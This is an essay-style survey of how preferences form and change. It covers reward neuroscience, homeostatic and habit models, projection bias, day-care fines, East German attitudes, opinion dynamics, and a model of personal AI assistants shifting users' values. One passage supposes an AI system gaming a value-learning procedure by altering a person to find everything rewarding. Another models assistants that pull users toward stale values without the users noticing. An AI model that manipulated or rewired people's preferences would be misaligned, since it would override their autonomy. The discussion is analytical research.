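Neural firing does not by itself amount to a preference, but behaviour can reveal one. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) gave twelve rats squirts of strong salt solution, each preceded by a metal lever sliding out of the wall. After at least fifty pairings, the rats turned away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. When they were later short of sodium, they approached it the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Five days later, with their sodium restored, they had partly gone back to avoiding it. They had mostly liked the solution the last time they tasted it, so a bad memory of the taste can't explain the return to avoidance.

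The rats had learned nothing new about the lever when they first approached it, so a change in belief about what it predicts doesn't explain their behaviour. It looks like a change in taste that comes and goes with the body's state. But the result depends on how researchers test for it. Robinson and Berridge note that in other experiments, sodium-depleted rats did not perform actions that would get them salt until they had tasted it again while depleted. They suggest that their own rats changed at once because a distinctive cue was in front of them.

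### Wanting and liking

Psychologists who study reward distinguish *wanting*, the attraction to a thing or to a cue for it, from *liking*, the pleasure of getting it. In rats, they measure wanting by approach and nibbling, and liking by facial reactions. A rat sticks out its tongue and licks its paws at a pleasant taste and gapes at an unpleasant one. Sodium depletion raised both wanting and liking. When the depleted rats finally tasted the salt, they showed forty times as many signs of pleasure as on any earlier day and less than half as many signs of disgust.

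Drugs can separate wanting from liking. In another experiment that Zhang and colleagues report, rats learned that one cue preceded a second cue, which preceded sugar. The second cue made them most eager to approach the dish. Some rats then received repeated heavy doses of amphetamine. A month later, their neurons responded more strongly to the second cue, but showed no comparable rise for the first cue, which carried the most information, or for the sugar itself. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the drug had increased wanting without increasing either liking or the expectation of reward. That conclusion depends on their reading of what the neurons encode, but it fits other evidence about the brain. Berridge and Robinson write in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* that wanting depends on large and robust systems that include dopamine, while liking depends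 on smaller, more fragile ones that do not need it. They regard addiction as mainly an excess of wanting, and a utility function that an economist derives from an addict's choices would include that excess.

Zhang and colleagues model the effect of the body with a factor *κ* (kappa), which modifies a learned value *r* when the animal meets the cue. When a bodily state only strengthens or weakens an attraction, they multiply, giving *κ* × *r*. When it turns a repulsive thing into an attractive one, they add, giving *r* + log *κ*. With *κ* = 1, both formulas leave the learned value unchanged. In their simulations the salt cue has a learned value of about −1.3. With *κ* = 5, adding gives −1.3 + 1.6 = 0.3, so the cue becomes attractive, whereas multiplying would give −6.5 and make it more repulsive.

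The model separates what an animal has learned from what it wants now, but it doesn't derive *κ*, so the modeller has to set it for each appetite and choose whether to add or multiply. Appetites can also affect choices about things that don't satisfy them. The Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry* describes an experiment in which people who had fasted for ten hours, or had eaten within the last two, chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, such as five chocolate bars at once or ten in four hours. Hunger affected choices about things other than food as well.

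### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the value of an outcome from the condition of the body. Homeostasis is the body's regulation of variables such as temperature and blood sugar, each of which has a set point. If *hᵢ* is the current level of variable *i* and *hᵢ*\* is its set point, the animal's *drive* is

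*D*(*H*) = (Σ |*hᵢ*\* − *hᵢ*|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

where *H* stands for all the levels together, and *n* and *m* control how steeply drive rises as the body moves away from balance. An outcome that changes the levels by *K* has a reward equal to the reduction in drive:

*r*(*H*, *K*) = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*)

Suppose that *n* = 4, *m* = 2 and only blood sugar is out of balance. Drive is then the square of the shortfall. A snack that raises blood sugar by 2 units has these rewards:

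| Shortfall before the snack | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The snack is worth most to the hungriest animal, and it is a punishment for one already in balance. Its value also depends on other needs. If the animal with a shortfall of 6 is also 5 units short of water, the snack reduces its drive only from about 43.8 to 29.7, so the snack is worth 14 instead of 20. This matches the observation that thirst makes food less rewarding.

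Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises its total reward also minimises its total deviation from the set point, provided that it discounts the future, giving later rewards and deviations less weight. The theorem fails without discounting, because an animal that goes from balance to a shortfall of 6 and back receives −36 and then +36, which sum to zero, the same total as if it had stayed in balance. If each step's reward has 0.9 times the weight of the previous step's, the total is −36 + 0.9 × 36 = −3.6, and the animal has a reason to avoid the shortfall.

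The model also explains why animals prepare for a need they do not yet have. Alcohol lowers a rat's temperature, but when a cue preceded each injection, the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal learns to raise its temperature when it receives the cue because this reduces how far its temperature will later fall from normal.

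The findings on salt partly fit the model. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that the activity of dopamine neurons in rats fell below normal when the rats tasted salt, but that after sodium depletion the neurons responded to salt more strongly than they had to sugar. The rats at the lever are harder to explain. If they had stored only the rewards and punishments they had received, they would have stored only punishments for that lever. To approach it as soon as they saw it again, they had to remember the taste it predicted and revalue that taste for their present condition. Keramati and Gutkin do assume that animals can estimate from a food's taste how far it will restore balance.

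The drive function never changes. In that respect the model resembles Stigler and Becker's, but it uses a measurable bodily variable instead of an unseen stock of capital. It works well for food, water and warmth, but nobody knows what the set point would be for a wish to have written a novel.

### Choosing a snack for next week

People often have to make choices in one physical or mental state that will take effect when they are in another. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked office workers to choose either fruit or junk food as a snack they would receive in a week. Some chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. The snack would also arrive at one of these two times. When it was due in the late afternoon, 78% of those who chose while hungry picked junk food, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten. When it was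 due after lunch, the figures were 42% and 26%. The workers allowed for how hungry they would be next week, but their current hunger also affected their choices.

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, explain such results as a mistake about future tastes. Someone now in condition *s* predicts the utility of consuming *c* in a future condition *s*′ as

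*ũ*(*c*, *s*′ | *s*) = (1 − *α*) × *u*(*c*, *s*′) + *α* × *u*(*c*, *s*)

where *α* lies between 0 and 1. At *α* = 0 the prediction is correct, and at *α* = 1 the person expects to feel exactly as they do now. In between, they are right about the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate by how much.

Suppose that crisps have utility 10 for a worker when hungry and 2 when full, and that an apple has utility 6 when hungry and 5 when full. The worker has just had lunch and is choosing a snack for an afternoon next week, when they will be hungry. With *α* = 0.6, the predicted utility of the crisps is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, and that of the apple is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.4. The worker therefore orders the apple, but next week would prefer the crisps, which will have utility 10 compared with 6 for the apple. The worker knew that hunger would make crisps more appealing, but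 expected their utility to rise only from 2 to 5.2.

The snack choices do not prove that the workers made this mistake. Someone who has just eaten may correctly foresee a craving for crisps and order an apple to stop themselves giving in. That explanation works less well for hungry workers who ordered junk food for a time when they would be full, since few people plan to eat more crisps than they will want. But these workers might have cared less about their health when they ordered, without being wrong about what they would want next week. To tell an error from a conflict between present and future tastes, we would need to ask people what they expect to want and compare their answers with what they later want.

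### Habits

With habits, today's choice helps to produce tomorrow's condition. A simple habit-formation model is

*u*(*cₜ*, *sₜ*) = *v*(*cₜ* − *sₜ*), with *sₜ*₊₁ = (1 − *δ*) × *sₜ* + *δ* × *cₜ*

where *cₜ* is consumption in year *t*, *sₜ* is the level the person has become used to, and *δ* is the speed at which they get used to a new one. The function *v* rises, but each additional unit adds less.

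Suppose someone with no previous habit starts eating out four times a month. Let *v*(*x*) = 10√*x* and *δ* = 0.5. In the first year their utility is 10 × √4 = 20. The same four meals yield about 14 in the second year, when the habit has risen to 2, and 10 in the third, when it is 3. A fifth meal would have added 2.4 in the first year but would add 4.1 in the third. The diner enjoys the meals less and wants another one more, which is roughly how people describe an addiction. Stigler and Becker would explain the same behaviour by a fall in the diner's ability to enjoy restaurants. Both accounts can use the same equations, so the choice between them depends on whether *s* measures a skill or a standard of comparison.

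Projection bias makes habits more harmful. With *α* = 0.5, in the first year the diner expects the third year's meals to yield 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15, but they will yield 10. Loewenstein and colleagues show that people who form habits and have this bias consume too much early in life and, as the years pass, spend more and save less than they had planned.

### Concepts that carry feelings

Friendship and privacy have no known set point, and people don't get used to them in quite the way they get used to restaurants. Sotala proposes a broader account that starts from the difference between *reward* and *value* in reinforcement learning. A reward comes from the present situation, and a situation's value is the total reward a learner can expect from then on. Suppose that one situation brings a reward and four others each lead to it in a single step. Those four have similar value, so a learner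 would benefit from grouping them together, even if they look quite different. Sotala cites an AI system that learned to play Atari games and came to represent game positions of similar value in similar ways, including some that looked different.

On this proposal, human values are concepts that group situations in which people have previously received rewards. These rewards include food, the absence of pain, pleasant emotions and moral approval. The concepts become associated with positive or negative feelings, which psychologists call *affect*, and people come to value the things these concepts cover for their own sake. A person can go on valuing something after the original reward has stopped.

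The feeling depends on the context. Someone may walk happily down a street by day but be repelled by it when alone there at night, because fear makes them sort places into safe and dangerous. Feelings also spread. Someone who is afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then grow anxious about any occasion on which a friend might suggest the zoo.

An AI system that used this account would first identify what a person finds rewarding, then map their concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, such as a sky full of aircraft, it would estimate how rewarding the person would find life in that world, and from this how much they would come to value it. Someone could game this procedure by altering the person to find everything rewarding. Sotala's safeguard is to evaluate the system's own actions in the same way, so that the system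 must not rewrite the person's brain if their present values would reject this.

The proposal puts a mechanism in place of the black box that Sotala objected to, but it doesn't settle which context should count. A system that mapped someone's feelings about that street at midnight would get a different map from one that mapped them at noon, and neither map would show which is the better guide to where the person should live. Sotala puts liking before wanting but calls that choice a preliminary conjecture. Sotala also says the framework is still not specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, such as an addict's desire to be free of the craving.

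### An agent that picks its own weights

Hunger may affect choices partly by changing how much weight people give to different considerations. In *The Hungry Lens*, March and Gluth found that hungry people gave more weight to taste relative to health when choosing food. In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) used a method they call Dynamic Preference Inference to build an artificial agent whose weights also shift with its circumstances. In one simulated environment, the agent queues for food while its energy runs down, and at each step it either waits or cuts in. It receives separate scores for progress, time, fairness, energy and meeting a deadline. In another, it crosses a maze in which the deadline may suddenly shorten, new hazards may appear or movement may start to use twice as much energy.

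The agent has no given weights for these scores. At each step, it does the following:

1. A neural network reads the last few situations and produces a probability distribution over possible weightings. Cao and colleagues call this the *posterior*, the usual term for beliefs that take account of evidence. Each weighting *ω* is a list of positive numbers that sum to 1.
2. The agent draws eight candidate weightings from the distribution.
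3. For each candidate, it predicts its future total on every score, multiplies each total by its weight and adds up the results.
4. It adopts the candidate with the highest sum and chooses its next action by those weights.

Suppose there are only two scores, and the agent expects a total of −5 for fairness and +5 for energy whichever weighting it adopts. A weighting of 0.8 on fairness and 0.2 on energy gives 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. Equal weights give 0, and a weighting of 0.3 on fairness and 0.7 on energy gives 2. The agent adopts the last weighting because it gives the highest result. It therefore gives fairness less weight because it expects to do badly at it. By the same rule, a student who was failing maths and doing well in French would conclude that French was more important. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for a human version of this, in which people stop wanting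 what they cannot get.

The rule also compares numbers that have no common scale. Adding 20 to the fairness total regardless of what the agent does cannot change which action is best under any given weighting. But the three sums become 13, 10 and 8, so the agent now adopts the weighting that favours fairness most. The walker who considered moving to a rainy city had the same difficulty comparing two sets of tastes.

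Cao and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They warn that simply maximising the weighted sum could make the weights swing or exploit temporary fluctuations, so they add terms to the training that steady the weights. One keeps the distribution close to a neutral starting point, and another makes the network's prediction agree with the weighting the agent adopts. However, a further term rewards weightings that point in the same direction as the agent's returns, to discourage the agent from giving weight to what it can't currently attain. This term reinforces the tendency to value whatever is going well.

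Calling this *inference* is also questionable. To train the posterior, Cao and colleagues treat a weighting as more probable the higher the weighted return it assigns to recent experience, using the expression exp(*β* × *U*). The same expression appears in the formula for noisy human choice, where the utilities are fixed and the formula gives the probability of each option, so an observer can infer utilities from choices. Cao and colleagues instead hold the experience fixed and vary the utilities. They therefore treat a weighting as more probable because it would make the agent more satisfied, and there is no person whose actual priorities could show it to be wrong.

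In the experiments, the agent did much better than one with fixed weights. Cao and colleagues also tested agents that they trained to maximise a single measure:

| Agent | Queue: average return | Queue: success | Maze: average return | Maze: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −24.2 | 17% | −223.6 | 0% |
| Fixed weights | −4.2 | 10% | 16.2 | 1% |
| Dynamic Preference Inference | 10.3 | 40% | 30.2 | 59% |
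| Trained only for return | 15.0 | 1% | 85.6 | 0% |
| Trained only for success | −5.6 | 47% | −15.3 | 61% |

The fixed weights were a weak baseline, since in the queue even random actions got food more often. The agent that always aimed for success achieved it slightly more often in both environments than the agent with shifting weights, and the agent that always aimed for return earned more return. Of the five, only Dynamic Preference Inference did reasonably well on both measures.

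Those measures stayed the same throughout, so the shifting weights were a means to ends that Cao and colleagues had fixed. This use is sensible, because an agent may do better by giving speed more weight when a deadline shortens, and experimenters can check whether it does. But a single utility function that values food before the deadline and penalises cutting in could also lead an agent to wait when there is time and cut in when there is not, just as the walker with fixed tastes goes out in the sun and stays in when it rains. The experiments support changing weights to control an agent whose success someone else can measure, but not choosing what to value by how well one expects to score.

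## Preferences shaped by other people and by institutions

Bowles quotes three psychologists who hold that babies are born with a few preferences, such as a liking for sweetness and an aversion to pain, and that people acquire nearly all the others from the culture they grow up in. He compares this to picking up an accent, which people do through exposure, without intending to. Economic institutions also affect preferences, because they determine whom people deal with, on what terms, and what they do all day.

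### What markets and jobs teach

Bowles describes several ways a response to a situation can become a lasting preference. Repetition can turn an act into a habit. People also apply what works in one part of their lives to other parts. In an experiment by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke, less than four hours of work on set tasks changed people's views on how to organise a work group, and even their abstract values about the individual and society, although nobody had mentioned these subjects. People are uncomfortable acting against their values. The psychologist Leon Festinger therefore expected that a factory worker who became a foreman, and suddenly had to give orders, would fairly soon adopt the opinions of other foremen.

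Economists could ignore such effects as long as they thought of trade as like buying fruit from a stall, where neither side needs to know what the other is like. But an employment contract cannot specify exactly how hard someone will work, so the firm's output depends on its employees' work ethic. A job that lasts for decades gives the employer time to influence that work ethic.

Bowles describes five ways institutions affect preferences. Markets frame the same options differently from other settings, such as a government office. Payment can change the satisfaction people get from doing something well or by their own choice. Lasting relationships reward a reputation for honesty more than brief, anonymous ones do. Jobs shape the people who do them, and institutions change how adults raise and teach children. Bowles admits that few of these effects have evidence that would convince a confirmed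 sceptic. For example, he knew of no evidence that choices people make because of a market setting persist after they leave it.

### Late parents in Haifa

A field study of ten private day-care centres shows how hard it is to tell what an institution has changed. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded how many parents collected their children late each week for twenty weeks. The centres closed at four, and a teacher had to stay with any child still there. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who were at least ten minutes late, at a time when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. They cancelled the fine at the start of week 17.

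| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 (fine in force) | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine doubled lateness, and cancelling it did not bring lateness back down. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. One is that the fine changed only the parents' beliefs about the penalty for being late. Their contract did not mention lateness, so they might have feared that a centre would expel a child whose parents were late too often. They could infer from the fine that the worst they faced was a charge of 10 shekels, and they could go on believing this after the centres cancelled it.

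The other explanation is that the fine changed which norm applied. Parents may have seen a teacher who stayed late as doing them a favour they should not abuse. Once lateness had a price, they may have seen it as a service they could buy as often as they liked. To explain the last four weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They concede that their data cannot refute either explanation, but a related experiment of theirs gives some support to the one based on norms. They paid people a flat fee to answer fifty questions from an IQ test and promised some of them a bonus for each correct answer. Those promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those promised no bonus, although there was no penalty for them to learn about.

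Neither explanation requires the parents' preferences to have changed. They may always have wanted an extra half hour and disliked imposing on the teacher, and the fine may have changed only whether they thought they were imposing. Bowles identifies a changed preference by its effect on behaviour in other settings, but nobody recorded whether these parents also started arriving late elsewhere.

In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) found the same rise at ten centres over eighteen weeks. The families that had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most, as one would expect if they had the most use for the extra time. Fines don't always have this effect. In an online survey by other researchers, people who were given a description of the situation expected to be late less often with a fine and to return to their old habits once it was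 removed.

### Germany after reunification

The division of Germany allows a test on a much larger scale. The Allies split the country in 1945 for reasons unrelated to what Germans wanted from the state, and the East lived under communism until 1990. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used a household survey that asked in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for families, the unemployed, the sick, the old and people who need care. They counted the answers "only the state" and "mostly the state" as pro-state. They classed people as East German if they had lived there before reunification, wherever they lived when surveyed.

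*Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) added answers from 2017. In 1997, East Germans were 14.8 to 17.8 percentage points more likely to give a pro-state answer than West Germans of similar age, income and education. For scale, *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?* reports that on most of the five questions, West Germans differed more from East Germans in 1997 than from migrants from Turkey, Poland, Russia or Kazakhstan.

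The gap narrowed by 3.6 to 6.5 points between 1997 and 2002, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years. Convergence then slowed. The gap on help for the sick narrowed by only 1.5 points over the next fifteen years, to 9.8 points in 2017, and at that pace would take another 98 years to close.

Communism may not have caused the whole gap. About three million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who liked a strong state may have been more inclined to stay. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that if migration alone had caused the gap, it would not have shrunk, but individual East Germans moved towards Western views after reunification. Later data weaken this reply, because Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln found no further significant convergence within individuals after 2002. But migration does not so easily explain why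 the gap was larger among older people, who had lived under communism for longer.

The survey answers also combine several kinds of change. NBER's summary *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (2006) attributes about a third of the gap to the East having become poorer and so gaining more from redistribution, which requires no change in taste. East Germans were also more likely to believe that social conditions, more than effort, decide how people fare, and that belief gives people a new reason to want the state to help. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln think that East Germans had also become used to a state that looked after them, which would be a change in taste. They find evidence for both effects. The gap passes Bowles's test because an attitude formed under one system affected answers under another, but beliefs can outlast a system too. Tastes probably changed to some extent, but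 nobody knows how much.

Among people born in the 1990s, who never lived under communism, those whose parents came from East Germany were still more likely to give pro-state answers than those with West German parents, whichever part of Germany they now lived in.

### Averaging and stubbornness

Mathematical models of social influence represent each person's view as a number and give a rule for how other people's views change it. In a model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, everyone repeatedly adopts a weighted average of the group's current views, including their own:

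*vᵢ*(*t* + 1) = Σ *wᵢⱼ* × *vⱼ*(*t*)

Here *vᵢ*(*t*) is person *i*'s view in round *t*, and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight that *i* gives to person *j*. Each person's weights sum to 1.

Suppose two flatmates, Anna and Ben, cook together. Anna wants no vegetarian dinners and Ben wants six a week. In each round of discussion, both move to a weighted average of their current views. Anna gives her own view a weight of 0.8 and Ben's 0.2, while Ben gives his own 0.6 and Anna's 0.4. After one round, Anna wants 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 vegetarian dinners and Ben wants 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. After two rounds they want 1.68 and 2.64, and they eventually agree on 2. The result is closer to Anna's starting point because she gives Ben's view less weight than he gives hers. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) states that, in general, a group reaches agreement if and only if, after some number of rounds, at least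 one person's starting view has some weight in everybody's current view.

Real groups often go on disagreeing. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model allows for this by pulling each person back towards their starting view. *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) writes the rule with a number *sᵢ* between 0 and 1 for each person's openness to influence:

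*vᵢ*(*t* + 1) = *sᵢ* × Σ *wᵢⱼ* × *vⱼ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*) × *vᵢ*(0)

When *sᵢ* = 1 this is DeGroot's rule, and when *sᵢ* = 0 the person keeps their original preference. If Anna and Ben both have an openness of 0.5, they settle at 0.75 and 4.5 dinners. For Ben, the average is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 3, and 4.5 is halfway between 3 and his original 6. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) notes that this model, unlike many models of opinion, has experimental support from small and medium-sized groups.

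If Anna moves out, Ben still wants 2 vegetarian dinners a week under DeGroot's rule, but goes back to 6 under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) interprets the starting view in the Friedkin-Johnsen model as a private opinion that never changes, and the changing number as the opinion a person expresses. On that reading, Ben's taste stayed the same, and living with Anna affected only what he asked for. The equations also don't specify whether the number represents a taste or a belief. If Ben eats less meat because he thinks it is unhealthy, Anna may have changed his beliefs about nutrition.

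### Parents, peers and conformity

The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier model how tastes pass from one generation to the next. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the population has taste *a* and everyone else has taste *b*. A parent with taste *a* passes it on directly with probability *dₐ*, and a parent with taste *b* does so with probability *d*_b. A child who does not take after the parent copies someone at random from the population. A child of an *a* parent therefore acquires taste *a* with probability *dₐ* + (1 − *dₐ*) × *q*, and the fraction with taste *a* in the next generation is

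*q*′ = *q* + *q* × (1 − *q*) × (*dₐ* − *d*_b)

If 20% of parents have taste *a*, and *d*_a = 0.5 while *d*_b = 0.1, then 60% of their children have taste *a*, as do 18% of other parents' children. The share of people with taste *a* therefore rises from 20% among the parents to 26.4% among the children.

In Bisin and Verdier's model, parents choose how much effort to put into passing on their tastes. They judge their children's lives by their own tastes, so they want their children to share those tastes. Parents in a minority have more reason to make an effort, because a child who copies a stranger will probably acquire the majority's taste. As the minority grows, its parents make less effort, and the mix of tastes settles where *dₐ* = *d*_b, with both surviving. The children of East German parents resemble their parents whatever their neighbours think, which fits the model's claim that parents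 pass on their tastes, but the survey does not show whether these parents made any effort to do so.

Bowles's own model adds conformity, a tendency to copy whatever is common. Let *p* be the fraction of people with trait *x*, and let *D* be how much better off people are with the rival trait *y*. In slightly simplified notation, trait *x* spreads when

*c* × *σ* × (*p* − *k*) > (1 − *c*) × *D*

where *c* is the weight of conformity relative to material success, *σ* is its strength, and *k* is the fraction at which it favours neither trait. Suppose that *c* = 0.5, *σ* = 1, *k* = 0.5 and *D* = 0.2. Trait *x* then spreads if more than 70% of people already have it, even though they would do better with *y*. The survival of a custom is therefore no evidence that it benefits the people who follow it.

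Institutions can alter every quantity in the model. Bowles cites Erich Fromm and Michael Maccoby, who studied a Mexican village and argued that when an economy changes, people whose character had made them misfits may be best suited to the new conditions. They prosper, others imitate them, and some gain power over laws and schools, which lets them influence children other than their own.

### An assistant that remembers

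A personal AI assistant could be another such influence. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has one. The three work at Google DeepMind. They represent a person's values by a list of numbers *V*, the assistant's estimate of those values by *M*, and the values that would serve the person best in current social conditions by *E*. At each step the assistant moves its estimate part of the way towards the person's present values:

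*M*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *λ*) × *M*(*t*) + *λ* × *V*(*t*)

The person's values change under four influences:

*V*(*t* + 1) = *V*(*t*) + *ε* + *w*ₛ × (*N* − *V*) + *α* × (*M* − *V*) + *w* × (*E* − *V*)

*ε* is small random exploration. *N* is the average of the neighbours' values, so the next term pulls the person towards the group, as in DeGroot's model. The last term represents learning from the environment at rate *w*. The remaining term is the assistant's pull. The assistant acts on its estimate of what the person values, and the model assumes that living with the assistant draws the person towards that estimate. If the person is changing, the estimate always lags behind. Tomašev and colleagues call *α* "alignment strength", which they acknowledge is an unusual usage. It measures the assistant's influence. They compare the assistant's pull to the stubborn pull in the Friedkin-Johnsen model,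 except that the anchor here slowly follows the person.

We can work out the effect when *E* moves at a steady speed *v*, leaving out neighbours and exploration. In the long run, *V* and *M* must move at speed *v* too. For *M* to do so, it has to trail *V* by *v*/*λ*, so the assistant holds the person back by *α* × *v*/*λ* at each step. If the person trails *E* by a distance *L*, learning moves them forward by *w* × *L*. The difference between the two must equal *v*, which gives

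*L* = (*v*/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*)

This agrees with the paper's derivation. With *v* = 0.01, *w* = 0.1, *α* = 0.2 and *λ* = 0.05, the lag is 0.1 × (1 + 4) = 0.5, compared with 0.1 without an assistant.

The person may not notice, because the model assumes that people stop relying on an assistant only when it misjudges *them*, and the distance between *V* and *M* is *v*/*λ* = 0.2 however strong the pull. The probability of using the assistant is exp(−*γ* × 0.2²), or 82% at the default *γ* = 5. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They measure the success of a set of values at distance *d* from *E* by exp(−2*d*²), and delegated tasks succeed according to *M* instead of *V*. In the example, average success is 0.42, compared with 0.98 for someone with no assistant and 0.86 for someone whose assistant does the same tasks but exerts no pull.

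The simulations followed 1,000 people and represented each person's values with sixty numbers. When *E* drifted, people with more influential assistants fell further behind and did worse. After a sudden shift in *E*, recovery took longer when the pull was stronger, and much longer when *α* was above 0.25 and *λ* was below 0.1. In one run of 150 steps, *E* jumped by 1.5 at step 30. People with *α* = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with *α* = 0.5 stayed far from *E* and kept using their assistants.

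Tomašev and colleagues describe the people with *α* = 0.5 as trapped and present such results as evidence of value lock-in. But they also prove that in their model the effect of any single shock eventually dies away. With the default values of *w* and *λ*, the distance to *E* halves about every 14 steps with no assistant, every 30 with *α* = 0.1 and every 90 with *α* = 0.5. A run that ends 120 steps after the shock is too short to distinguish a trap from a slow recovery. Under steady drift, people's values still move as fast as *E* does, but further behind it. The basic model therefore shows a delay, which an assistant that updated its estimate faster would shorten. In the worked example, raising *λ* from 0.05 to 1 would cut the lag from 0.5 to 0.12, although Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updating might make a real system oscillate.

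Two extensions have effects that do not fade. In one, *E* itself moves towards the population's average values at a rate *κ*, because institutions respond to what people want. Its long-run speed then falls to

*v* / (1 + (*κ*/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*))

With *κ* = 0.1 and the other values unchanged, *E* moves at a rate of 0.005 without assistants and about 0.0017 with them, so the assistants slow change in society as well as in its members.

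The other extension concerns groups with different needs. Suppose the best values are fixed at +1 for one group and −1 for the other. If *w* and *w*ₛ are both 0.05, contact between the groups draws them to about +0.33 and −0.33. Ordinary assistants don't change this result, because their estimates eventually catch up with their users. But if developers pull every assistant towards the same fixed values, halfway between the groups, the assistants keep pulling their users towards the middle. With a developers' pull of 0.1 on each assistant and the default *α* and *λ*, the groups end up at +0.25 and −0.25. With the same pull but no contact between the groups, they would settle at +0.5 and −0.5.

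### Is there a best set of values?

Much of the case against a strong pull follows from *E*'s role in the model. People learn from *E*, and the model scores them by how close they are to it, so anything that slows their learning lowers their score. The assistant has no way to help. It cannot explain new conditions to the person, and its outdated estimate makes it worse than the person at delegated tasks. Tomašev and colleagues prove that under steady drift any increase in *α* makes the person worse off, but these assumptions nearly guarantee that result.

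The idea that each environment has a best set of values is most plausible for conventions, such as how punctual to be. Even then, what is best depends on what other people do. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that their day-care centres could have had two stable patterns. Neither is the single best one for a day-care centre, because a single late parent makes a teacher stay behind when most parents are punctual, but one more hardly inconveniences the teacher when many are already late.

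For political and moral values, the assumption is much harder to accept. If *E* stands for whatever values help people get on in their society, an East German who quietly rejected the regime in 1970 was badly adapted to it. By the same measure, a pensioner in Leipzig who still thought after 1990 that the state should look after the sick was badly adapted too. But that pensioner disagrees with many West Germans about what the state owes people, and may be right. West Germans moved towards the pro-state view between 1997 and 2017. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not distinguish helpful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights, and say that an attachment to earlier values could protect people against harmful change.

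Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the assistant's pull whenever the person's values are far from *E*, but this remedy has the same difficulty. The assistant would need to know which values were best to tell that the person had fallen behind. They suggest using indirect signals, but a signal such as social success would lead the assistant to weaken its pull toward a dissident's principles just when the dissident was suffering most for them.

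Even without *E* as a standard, the model implies that an assistant which draws people towards an old picture of themselves will slow changes in their values, good or bad. Whether real assistants do this is an empirical question. The experiments that Tomašev and colleagues cite show AI systems moving people towards positions the systems argued for, which is different from moving them towards their own earlier values.

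## Wanting something in the world and wanting a state of mind

Hunger, neighbours and AI assistants can all affect what people want, but they are not usually the things people want. A hungry diner wants pie because of hunger, but the wish is for pie. A drug that removed the hunger without feeding the diner would end the wish without satisfying it.

Three questions about a preference are easy to confuse: what it is about, what it depends on, and what satisfies it. A preference may be about something in the world, such as a pie, or something in the person's own mind, such as relief from hunger pangs. It may depend on something else, such as blood sugar. What satisfies it may be having what the person wanted, or only feeling that they have it. Someone who gives directions to a lost hiker hopes that the hiker will get down the mountain before dark. If the hiker does, that hope is satisfied, even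 if the person who gave the directions never hears of it. A nervous student's wish to feel calm, by contrast, is about a state of mind, though it depends on something outside the mind, the exam next morning.

### The mind that chooses and the minds it imagines

Since people choose with their minds, it can seem that all preferences must in the end be about states of mind. De Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, sets out an argument for this view in order to refute it:

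1. The outside world affects a person's choices only through the state of their mind.
2. The utility function behind those choices therefore takes a state of mind as its input, and not a state of the world.
3. So when people choose between outcomes, they can compare only the experiences they expect to have.

De Blanc calls a utility function of this kind *perception-determined*. Pleasure minus pain is an example, but the number of people alive is not. When someone says they would die to save others, believers in the argument reply that this person must expect enough satisfaction in their last moments to outweigh the rest of their life.

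The first premise is true, but the step from 2 to 3 moves from one mind to another. Statement 2 is about the mind a person has while choosing, whereas statement 3 is about the mind they will have later, in the futures they are imagining. Each imagined future contains that later mind along with everything else, and the person can assign utility to any part of that future, such as how many people are alive or how many of them have ice cream. The person imagines these futures with their present mind, but their preferences can still be about the future world, just as an engineer's calculation on a laptop can be about a bridge.

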